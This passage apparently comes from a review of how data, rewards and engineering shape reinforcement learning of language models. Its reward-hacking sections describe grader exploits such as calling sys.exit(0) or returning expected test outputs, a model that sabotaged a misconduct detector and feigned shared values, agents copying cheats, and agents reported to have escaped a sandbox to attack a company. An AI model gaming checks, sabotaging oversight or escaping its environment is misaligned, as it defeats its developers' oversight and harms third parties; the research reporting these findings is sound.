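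Anthropic's documents included explanations of Claude's principles, while OpenAI used a published set of fictional scenarios. OpenAI also deliberately left out safety training, which might have built on what the model had read. Nobody has tried both sets of documents in the same training process, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Anthropic's results also cover only a few kinds of misconduct, mostly in mid-sized models.

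### Choosing problems for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, people choose which problems the model attempts. With GRPO, they try to avoid problems that the model always solves or always fails, since these produce no update. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that most selection methods still depend on hand-designed rules of thumb.

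In an extreme version from 2025, called one-shot RLVR, researchers trained a model on a single problem. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) write in *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* that a very small number of problems can produce large gains in reasoning, but that the result depends strongly on which problems are used.

Large gains from training on one problem would be good evidence for the pretraining view. The answer key for a single problem may contain only a few digits, which is too little information for a model to learn algebra or geometry from. If the model gets better at other problems, it must be relying largely on abilities it already had, perhaps by working more carefully or putting its answers in the right format. He et al. found a similar result when a model improved after training on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost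 always wrong. The choice of problem probably matters because the updates stop once the model always solves it.

With thousands of problems, careful selection seems to matter less. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex-RL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 problems, divided equally between mathematics, logic and science. Ordinary GRPO, which used all the attempts and weighted them in the usual way, raised average accuracy from 42.0% to 49.8%. The researchers then tried eight ways of selecting or reweighting the attempts, with 12 training runs for each. These were the results for three of them:

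| Rule | Difference from ordinary GRPO (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a problem only if two or three of five attempts are right | +0.08 | −0.67 to +0.82 |
| Keep half the attempts, choosing those with the most varied rewards | −0.58 | −1.39 to +0.23 |
| Keep the three attempts with the most reward per token | −0.90 | −1.87 to +0.08 |

None of the eight methods reliably beat ordinary GRPO. One method looked best after three runs but fell below ordinary GRPO after 12, so a smaller study could easily have recommended it. The choice of benchmarks also affected the ranking. For a related model, a ranking based mostly on mathematics had different methods at the top than one based on all three subjects, and the two rankings were weakly negatively correlated (−0.33).

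Part of this result follows from the arithmetic. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong have no effect on training, so removing them changes almost nothing. The strict rule in the table also discards groups with one or four right answers, which the model does learn from. Every method chose among attempts the model had already made, so none reduced the computation needed to generate them.

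Selecting problems in advance could save more. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups in the Big-Math collection would produce no update. A perfect selector would avoid these and get about 1.8 times as many useful groups from the same number of attempts. But testing each problem eight times beforehand takes as many attempts as one round of training on it with groups of eight, and the results go out of date as the model improves.

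*CircuitLens* (2026) scored problems using signals from inside the model and compared the selected problems with random ones. Selection improved results by up to 2.9% when the problems came from a varied collection, but had no detectable effect within a narrow collection of olympiad problems. The best choice also depended on the model. A 7-billion-parameter model learned more from unfamiliar problems, but many of those were too hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to learn from.

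This suggests that deciding what goes into the collection matters more than refining the selection within it. Liang and colleagues picked subjects with checkable answers and balanced them before applying any of their selection methods. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue changed the whole range of difficulty, the effect was far larger, because some of the ranges lay outside their model's edge of competence.

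### Written by people or chosen by people

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* that a common form of reinforcement learning can use the same loss as pretraining and fine-tuning. The model writes several answers, a verifier discards the wrong ones, and the right ones become training text. Each right answer gets a weight of one divided by the success rate, so if two of eight answers are right, each of those two gets a weight of 4. When the stages share a loss, the remaining decisions are which data to use, in what proportions and when.

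The timing of training data alone can affect accuracy. In one study, researchers trained small models on fixed collections of pretraining and mid-training text, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Mixing the mid-training text into the end of pretraining and all of reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy than using each kind of data in a separate stage, with the same total compute.

Reinforcement learning can be seen as training on text that the model wrote and that was selected by checking it against an answer key. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages that a model selected. The share of training text that people wrote is therefore a poor measure of how much people influenced the result.

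Solar Open describes a recent model pretrained on 19.7 trillion tokens, of which 4.5 trillion, or about 23%, came from other language models. The share rose from 10% at the start of pretraining to 64% in a later phase. In mid-training, it was about 80%. Much of that text consisted of difficult questions, each followed by two to five different solutions.

People still made many of the decisions. The team chose to give Korean a much larger share of the data than the roughly 0.8% it has of indexed web content. It also selected 400 billion tokens of financial, legal and medical text, which the *Solar Open Technical Report* describes as manual curation. Reading all of that text would take one person more than 2,000 years without a break, so the manual work must have been mostly choosing sources and checking samples. For general text, a model trained on examples that people had rated scored each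 document's educational value. As training went on, the team raised the required score until only the top 35% passed. In fine-tuning, people inspected the reasoning for the hardest questions before using it.

Token counts also understate some of the most influential work. A laboratory may pay a specialist to write a problem and its answer, or a supplier to build a simulated workplace where an AI agent can practise. These problems and simulations add very little text, but they determine which of the model's attempts earn a reward, and the model may make thousands of attempts at each problem.

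## How the reward decides what is learned

The people who choose the problems for reinforcement learning also have to write the reward, so they must define success precisely enough that a program or another model can apply the definition.

### What people specify

The simplest reward compares the model's final answer with an answer key. Someone has to supply the right answer and decide which forms of it to accept. A checker that accepts only "0.5" will mark "1/2" wrong, and the model will learn to avoid fractions.

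For code, the reward usually comes from unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Tests cover only the cases their author thought of. If the tests for a sorting program use three lists, a program that only returns three stored answers will pass.

Step-by-step scores rate each line of a solution instead of only the result. Producing them usually takes a lot of human work, except in artificial tasks such as the Carnegie Mellon arithmetic problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and trained a model to predict them. That model picked correct solutions more reliably than one trained only on final answers.

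Essays and advice have no answer key. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a second model, called a preference model, to give each answer a score r that fits those choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores two points higher than another answer, about 88% of raters should prefer A. People choose the raters and their instructions. The scores also reflect the raters' biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers.

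A written rubric makes the criteria explicit. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might assign five points for advising the user to call an ambulance, two for asking about medication and minus five for suggesting that the user wait until morning. Another model then reads the answer, decides which criteria it meets and adds up the points. People set the weights by judgement, as they did in the rewards for SCoRe and Self-Disagreement.

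Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses general principles in place of criteria for each question. In the first stage, a model answers harmful requests, criticises each answer against a principle and rewrites it. The model is then fine-tuned on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better follows a principle. These choices train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. People still judged which answers were helpful, but they did not label any as harmful or harmless. For harm, they mostly contributed a list of 16 principles, which the model applied to a very large number of comparisons.

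### Extra rewards that leave the goal alone

A reward that comes only at the end of a long task gives a beginner little to learn from, so people often add smaller rewards along the way. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which additions are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough estimate of how promising the state is. Whenever the learner moves from s to a new state s′, add

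F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that an addition of this form never changes which policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best, whatever the potentials. They also proved that any other addition based on states and actions makes the wrong policy best in some task.

The first part can be proved by summing the additions along a path with discounting. Every potential except the starting state's appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is −Φ(starting state). The learner can't change where it started, so every plan gains or loses the same amount.

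Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. At each step the learner can stay or move. Staying in B earns 1 and every other action earns 0. From A, the best plan is to move to B and stay there, which earns a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

If a designer tries to speed up learning by adding 9 points for every move from A to B, the learner can collect the bonus repeatedly by going back and forth. With potentials of 0 for A and 10 for B, the move from A to B still adds 9 points (0.9 × 10 − 0), but returning to A subtracts 10, and each step spent in B subtracts 1 (0.9 × 10 − 10).

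| Plan, starting in A | Original reward | With 9 points for each move to B | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to B and stay | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Go back and forth | 0 | 47.4 | 0 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same reasoning applies to step-by-step scores. If every sound step in a solution gets a point, a model can raise its reward by writing more steps. It can't do this when the reward for each step is the change in the estimated chance of success, because padding doesn't change that chance. SCoRe's bonus for progress doesn't take this form, so the total of its rewards would favour deliberate mistakes.

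The theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach, and badly chosen potentials can still slow learning. It also takes the original reward as given, so it does not help when that reward is wrong.

### When the score stops tracking quality

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built a training environment in which reward hacking happens reliably. They gave 103 programming problems wrong test cases, so that a correct program would fail. They also left a loophole in the grader, which passes any program that calls sys.exit(0) to stop and report success before the tests run. The prompt gave the model, Llama-3.3-70B, hints about this trick and a second one, recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. After 24 steps of GRPO, in the runs where the model had learned to cheat, it did so in nearly 100% of attempts.

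Under GRPO, a trick can spread after the model finds it once. If one attempt in a group of 16 uses the trick and the other 15 fail, the successful attempt gets a weight of about +3.87. On an easier problem that a quarter of the attempts solve honestly, each success gets only +1.73. GRPO therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on problems the model can't otherwise solve.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a similar pattern in 13 finished models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tasks offered shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that scores the work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Simple changes to close the loopholes cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many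 tasks as before.

Loopholes in a preference model are harder to close because nobody wrote them down. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured their effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they treated one large preference model's scores as the true quality. They used that model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" models on the labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the scores from both the proxy and the large model.

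The proxy's score kept rising, while true quality rose, peaked and fell. When the method was to write n answers and keep the one the proxy liked best, true quality followed

quality = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far this selection moves the answers from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. (Formally, d is the square root of the KL divergence, the same measure of distance that a KL penalty uses.) With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of about 6 answers gives a quality of 0.75. The best of about 150 gives 1.0, which is the peak, and the best of about 22,000 gives 0.75 again.

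Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve. Larger proxies and more labelled comparisons reduced the decline but did not remove it. A KL penalty did not raise the peak in these experiments and had much the same effect as stopping training early. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall even in preference-tuning methods that skip the separate preference model.

### Rewards unrelated to correctness

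If models are so quick to exploit the details of a reward, a reward with no useful content should teach them nothing. Rulin Shao and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards. These were the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| What earned a reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | +29.1 |
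| Matching the majority of the model's own answers | +27.1 |
| Matching an answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random chance, whatever the answer | +21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required format | +13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from training with rewards based on an answer key. This effect was largely confined to Qwen models. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards, and some got worse.

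Shao and colleagues' explanation begins with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit, learned in pretraining, of working through problems by writing Python code, which it could not run. Its answers were more accurate when they included code. The share of answers containing code rose from about 65% before training with rewards to more than 90% afterward, even when the rewards were random.

Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits even though, on average, they favour no answer over any other. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a safeguard that stops an update once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, but one with a probability of 90% can never reach it, because a 20% rise would take it past 100%. In their analysis, this imbalance favours what the model already tends to write. When they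 removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues proposed instead that Qwen had seen the test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word. It completed none from a newer set of problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have appeared in pretraining, correct rewards produced steady improvement and random rewards did not.

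The two explanations fit together. Making a model more consistent will raise its score if it has memorised many answers or has a habit that suits the test, but neither benefit would carry over to unfamiliar problems. Part of the gain may also be an artefact of measurement. Nikhil Chandak and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that several reinforcement learning papers reported lower starting scores for Qwen models than other evaluations found, which makes the gains from training look larger.

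A later paper, *Exploration v.s. Exploitation* (2025), argues that contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because they sometimes occur without it. It also found that making a model more confident was not enough to improve its answers.

The random-reward results support the pretraining view's prediction that a rough reward can bring out an ability the model already has. They are weak evidence against reward design in general, because the effect depended on one model family and mostly disappeared on new problems. But they undermine many claims that a particular reward is effective. A new reward that improves Qwen's score on an old benchmark may work no better than a random one, so researchers need to compare the two on new problems and on a second family of models.

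### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even an accurate reward can be consistent with more than one goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recalls a well-known example in which a program earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right. The reward was correct every time, but it was the same whether the program's goal was to get the coin or to run to the right.

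A reward for final answers also leaves a language model's reasoning undetermined. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained on such rewards use the reasoning they write. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and took two measurements before and after training.

Causal importance measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer at each cut with the probability after the full reasoning. If the model is just as sure of the answer with no reasoning, the score is zero.

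Sufficiency measures whether someone else could follow the reasoning. The researchers deleted the answer from the text and gave the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. If the model reached the same answer both times, the reasoning was sufficient.

Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On a task of rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy could rise while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

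Causal importance is an average over every cut-off point, so a model that works out the answer early and spends the rest of its reasoning checking it would get a low score even though its reasoning mattered. But Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended low, this worked about as well, which suggests that the reasoning had contributed little. The models were small and the puzzles fairly short, so the result may not carry over to problems that can't be solved in one step.

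Two changes fixed the problem. The first was fine-tuning the model on a small set of good worked solutions before reinforcement learning. This result fits the pretraining view's emphasis on where a model starts. The second was adding the two measurements to the reward, which made the reasoning more useful without changing accuracy and is good evidence for the design view.

### A verifier that helps on one task and harms on another

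Developers often use a strong model to grade answers when they have no answer key, and they may trust it because it has worked before. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, tested whether that trust is justified for models that answer questions about images. A Qwen model wrote four answers to each question, and a Gemini model scored them without seeing the correct answer. Preference tuning then trained the Qwen model to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

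On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, one such pairing raised accuracy by 9.6 points on the questions used for training and by 8.0 points on new ones. On MMMU, which covers 30 university subjects, six pairings raised accuracy by an average of 3.52 points on the training questions but lowered it by an average of 1.42 points on new ones.

Lin describes the problem in terms of directions. An update moves the weights in some direction, and so would an update based on correct labels. Fidelity, F, is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 when they agree exactly and 0 when they are at right angles. Transferability, T, compares the correct update on the training questions with the correct update on new questions. The verifier's update is certain to help on new questions, at least for a very small step, if

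arccos F + arccos T < 90°

For the MathVista pairing, F was 0.76 and T was 0.78, which correspond to angles of about 40.5° and 38.7°. They add up to just over 79°, which is below 90°, so the update passes. On one MMMU pairing, T was only 0.31, or about 72°, so the verifier's error could be at most about 18°. The verifier's actual update pointed slightly away from the helpful direction, with a cosine of −0.13.

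If the verifier ranks a wrong answer above a right one, the first update is the exact opposite of the correct one. In a simple model where a share ρ of otherwise identical pairs is reversed at random, the average update shrinks to 1 − 2ρ times its original size, so reversing a quarter of the pairs halves it.

Lin's remedy keeps a pair only if the verifier gives the preferred answer a score of at least 0.9. On one MMMU pairing, stricter selection of this kind raised the share of preferred answers that were correct from 52% to as much as 87%. Selecting pairs by the gap between the two answers' scores lowered that share to 47%, since a large gap may only mean that the other answer was terrible. Across the six pairings, the remedy changed the average result on new questions from a loss of 1.42 points to a gain of 0.98.

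The title attributes more of the problem to the verifiers than the results justify. Training on correct preferences raised scores by 6.67 points on the training questions but only 0.80 on new ones, so most of the shortfall on new questions would have occurred even with a perfect verifier. The verifiers' mistakes account for roughly the last two points, and the test had only 200 questions. The remedy beat the unfiltered method in all six pairings, but all six used the same questions, so they are not independent evidence.

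### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves outside the tasks where it learned to cheat. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments that were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model also did things it had not been trained to do. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to help with code for their own safety study, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misconduct.

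After ordinary training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks. The wording of the instructions during training made a much larger difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that prompts strictly forbidding cheating led to more misconduct elsewhere, while prompts permitting it cut that misconduct by 75–90%, although the model still cheated almost all the time. Their explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions also learns to be the kind of model that breaks rules. Anthropic calls the technique inoculation prompting and uses it in training Claude.

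Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with the environment described above. They combined three tests of misconduct into one score, where higher is worse. The tests included chances to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that learned to cheat scored 0.25–0.36. Models trained with the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" also cheated, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

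They then tried to give the model the same message in advance, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended that opinion in debates. But after learning to cheat, it scored 0.37–0.55, worse than models not trained on the documents. In another experiment, documents that linked cheating to particular ethical opinions did lead cheating models to adopt those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can replace an old one, in this case the one between cheating and bad character.

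Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from permission. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also raises the concern that common interventions can hide misconduct until particular triggers appear, instead of removing it.

In the experiments where permission to cheat did help, the reward and the cheating were nearly the same with and without it, but that one sentence in the prompt changed what the model learned more broadly. The reward determined which behaviour became more common, while how that behaviour generalised depended on what the model had previously learned about cheating.

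### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. It measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios that resemble ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The table combines the tracker's rates with others that Faisal reports.

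| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models with public weights were between 16.6% and 44.1%. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

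Rankings also depend on the test. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills, counting any attempt to go outside the task or break an explicit rule. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. Both Anthropic models cheated less often than the three OpenAI models, the opposite of Gray Swan's order, but the two organisations tested different models on different tasks.

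Agents that rarely cheat when working alone may cheat more often in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. The agents' weights did not change during the experiments, so the agents picked up the behaviour from the shared record alone.

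The consequences can reach beyond a test. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Developers can evidently change how often their models cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated at rates of 8.0–19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. AISI likewise attributes cheating largely to how a developer trains a model, not only to how capable the model is. The tracker can't show which part of the training made the difference, because better rewards, tighter environments, inoculation prompts and separate safety training could all lower the rate.

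## How much depends on engineering

Good problems and an accurate reward are of little use if training breaks down before the model has learned from them. Stability depends on choices unrelated to the subject matter, such as how far one update may move the weights, how precisely the computers do their arithmetic and how long an answer may be. A single trillion-weight model can be cited as evidence for both the experience view, which predicts that these choices matter less as models grow, and the design view, which predicts that runs fail unless they are made well.

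### What people supplied to Ring-Zero

Tang and colleagues presented Ring-2.5-1T-Zero in July 2026 as evidence for Sutton's lesson that scale eventually beats hand-designed methods. Like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model had no worked solutions to imitate. Its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% after the first stage of reinforcement learning to 92.5% after the second.

People still supplied a good deal:

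- **Answers.** Every problem came with a reference answer.
- **A format reward.** An attempt earned one point for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required markers.
- **A judge.** Simple rules checked the early answers. Later problems had answers that could take several valid forms, so a separate Qwen3 model compared them with the reference.
- **An order.** Easier problems came first, and harder ones replaced them after 2,800 steps.
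- **A length limit.** It started at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000.
- **A distillation stage.** Between the two stages, the researchers collected the model's shortest correct solutions and had the model cut the redundant parts. They then fine-tuned the original base model on the results.

The distillation stage alone raised accuracy on AIME 2026 from 84.2% to 88.1%, even though it started again from the base model.

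Some behaviour that Tang and colleagues describe as spontaneous also reflects these choices. When the model neared its length limit, it sometimes stopped reasoning and guessed. An unfinished answer earned nothing, while a guess in the right format earned at least one point.

Their claim about hand-made methods is mostly about instructions on how to reason. A smaller version of the model, with 104 billion weights, needed a specially designed reward to set out its reasoning clearly and check its own work. The trillion-weight model did both without one. This supports the experience view, but it doesn't show that the larger model could do without the fixes that kept training stable.

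### Removing the fixes

Tang and colleagues tested those fixes only on the 104-billion-weight model, because of the cost:

| Change to the training | Result |
|---|---|
| No KL penalty | The reward eventually crashes |
| Standard probability ratio | Training collapses within about 800 steps |
| Standard ratio with a filter for extreme values (IcePop) | Training collapses at around step 2,700 |
| Looser format rule | Answers grow rapidly and the reward stops rising |
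| Learning rate raised or lowered by half | Little difference |
| Length limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 16,000 | Answers nearly double in length for a marginally higher reward |

The format failure was a simple case of reward hacking. The looser rule required only one pair of markers, around the reasoning. The model met this requirement and gave an answer, but then kept writing garbled text. The stricter rule also required markers around the answer and gave no credit unless the model stopped immediately after them.

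Answers can also grow longer because of how the loss combines tokens. Suppose two correct attempts have the same weight, but one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 4,000. If the loss sums over tokens, the longer attempt has four times as many terms pushing the model towards it. Dividing by length removes this advantage. Tang and colleagues used the sum in the first stage, when the base model's answers were too short, and divided by length in the second.

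They also dropped the KL penalty in the second stage, and training remained stable. The penalty mattered when training began from a base model, but less once distillation had provided a better starting point.

### Two engines, two probabilities

The collapse at 800 steps came from a mismatch between two pieces of software. One generates the attempts and is built for speed, while the other calculates the weight changes. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order their sums differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token.

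The generating and training engines usually give a token almost the same probability, but for a few tokens the two probabilities can be far apart. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles several kinds of media, describes tokens with a probability above 40% in the generating engine and as little as 1% in the training engine. The report traces many collapses to a few such tokens, or even one, in an answer where the probabilities of the other tokens differed by only about 0.1 percentage points.

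A probability ratio can correct for this. Suppose the model reaches the same point in an answer 1,000 times, and the two engines give the next token probabilities of 40% and 1%:

1. The generating engine writes the token about 400 times. The training engine would have written it about 10 times.
2. The standard ratio compares the generating engine's current probability with its probability when it wrote the token. If the weights haven't changed since then, the ratio is 0.40/0.40 = 1, and all 400 appearances count in full.
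3. The corrected ratio puts the training engine's current probability on top: 0.01/0.40 = 0.025. The 400 appearances now count as 400 × 0.025 = 10, which is what the training engine would have produced.
4. If the probabilities are the other way round, the ratio is 0.40/0.01 = 40. That is right on average, but a single token could then dominate an update. Tang and colleagues therefore cap the ratio at 5.

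The cap makes the correction slightly wrong but keeps it stable. Some cap is necessary because a few enormous ratios can otherwise swamp the rest. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated that this made the bound on an update's error more than twenty times higher with the exact ratio than with no correction.

They also found that the mismatch was much worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, for example, uses 63 billion of its trillion weights at a time. A small rounding difference can send a token through different parts of the network in the two engines, and the error then grows from layer to layer.

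A fixed cap treats some tokens more harshly than others. If p is the training engine's probability for a token, and d is the token's odds in the training engine divided by its odds in the generating engine, then

ratio = p + (1 − p) × d

With d = 3, the ratio is 2.8 for a token with a probability of 10%, but only 1.1 for one with a probability of 95%. A cap of 2 on the ratio would cut the first but not the second, even though the engines differ equally on both tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues cap d instead. Their method had the highest average among those they tested on three mixture-of-experts models.

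It also shows how much a small detail can matter. For very confident tokens, the cap came so close to 1 that rounding in the stored probabilities triggered it. Without a minimum width for the cap, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

Other researchers address the cause of the mismatch rather than the ratio, by using more precise arithmetic or making both engines send each token through the same parts of the network. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes during training rather than being a fixed numerical fault, and proposes repeatedly halving the learning rate. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that the gap between their engines kept growing when they removed the KL penalty. So a run may need some protection against the mismatch, but more than one method may provide it.

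### Raising the ceiling or getting there faster

A change that helps in a short experiment may only speed up progress towards a result that the model would have reached anyway. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to tell the two apart. They fitted each run's success rate R to a curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

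Here C is the computing used, R₀ the starting success rate and A the ceiling the run approaches. M is the computing needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two hypothetical recipes both start at 30% and have B = 2. The first has a ceiling of 52% and gets halfway from 30% to that ceiling after 1,000 hours. The second has a ceiling of 61% but takes 2,500 hours to get halfway. A laboratory that could run recipes for only 1,000 hours would choose the first, which leads by 41% to 34% at that point, even though the second leads by 60% to 52% after 16,000 hours.

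In the real experiments, on mathematics with an 8-billion-weight model, one of the largest gains came from using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, where small differences between the engines are most pronounced. This raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated runs of the full recipe suggested a margin of error of about 0.02, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling. Letting the generating engine run without waiting for each update mostly saved time.

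The update rule mattered too. DAPO, a 2025 modification of GRPO, raises clipping's upper limit, typically from 20% to 28%, which helps the model keep making unusual choices. It also replaces problems whose attempts all get the same result and penalises overlong answers. CISPO, also from 2025, caps a token's ratio but still lets the model learn from that token, whereas ordinary clipping can remove it from the update. Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO's rule.

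Most of these differences shrank when the researchers combined the best choices into one recipe and then removed them one at a time. With DAPO's rule, the model reached a similar ceiling more slowly. Going back to less precise arithmetic hardly affected the 8-billion-weight model, though it still hurt a larger mixture-of-experts model.

Precise arithmetic and a capped ratio both protect against the same mismatch, so either may be enough when the other is present. Removing them one at a time can't show what would happen without both, so it doesn't prove that the individual fixes were unnecessary.

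The best rule also depends on the starting point. On Tang and colleagues' base model, CISPO learned fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO, but the faster rules were less stable. GSPO, which applies the ratio to a whole answer, did little to lengthen the base model's reasoning. Khatri and colleagues tested a model that already wrote out its reasoning, and found GSPO nearly as good as CISPO.

### A recipe with almost nothing in it

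In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that much of this engineering is optional. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 4,380 steps with ordinary GRPO, fixed settings and no KL penalty. The only special technique they kept was DAPO's higher clipping limit. The model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks. ProRL-V2, which was trained from the same starting model in nine stages, averaged 53.1% and used about twice as much compute. The same settings also worked on a second model.

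Adding techniques made the results worse. With a penalty for very long answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. When the researchers also added a verifier that wrongly rejected fewer correct answers, it levelled off at 45%. In both cases, the model's attempts became much less varied. The penalty had been part of DAPO, so a technique that helps in one recipe can hurt results in another.

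However, both starting models had already learned to reason from stronger models' solutions. Tang and colleagues could also drop the KL penalty after distillation, so a good starting point may provide the stability that other setups get from stabilising techniques. This would be consistent with the pretraining view. The models were also small, and He, Qu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the recipe would work at other sizes or outside mathematics.

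### Gains that come from chance

Comparisons between methods also have to allow for chance. Language models choose tokens partly at random, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. On small tests such as AIME 2024, scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds.

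Much of the variation in AIME 2024 scores between runs comes from the test's small size. It has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each one, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or about 8 points. Averaging ten runs reduces that to about 2.6.

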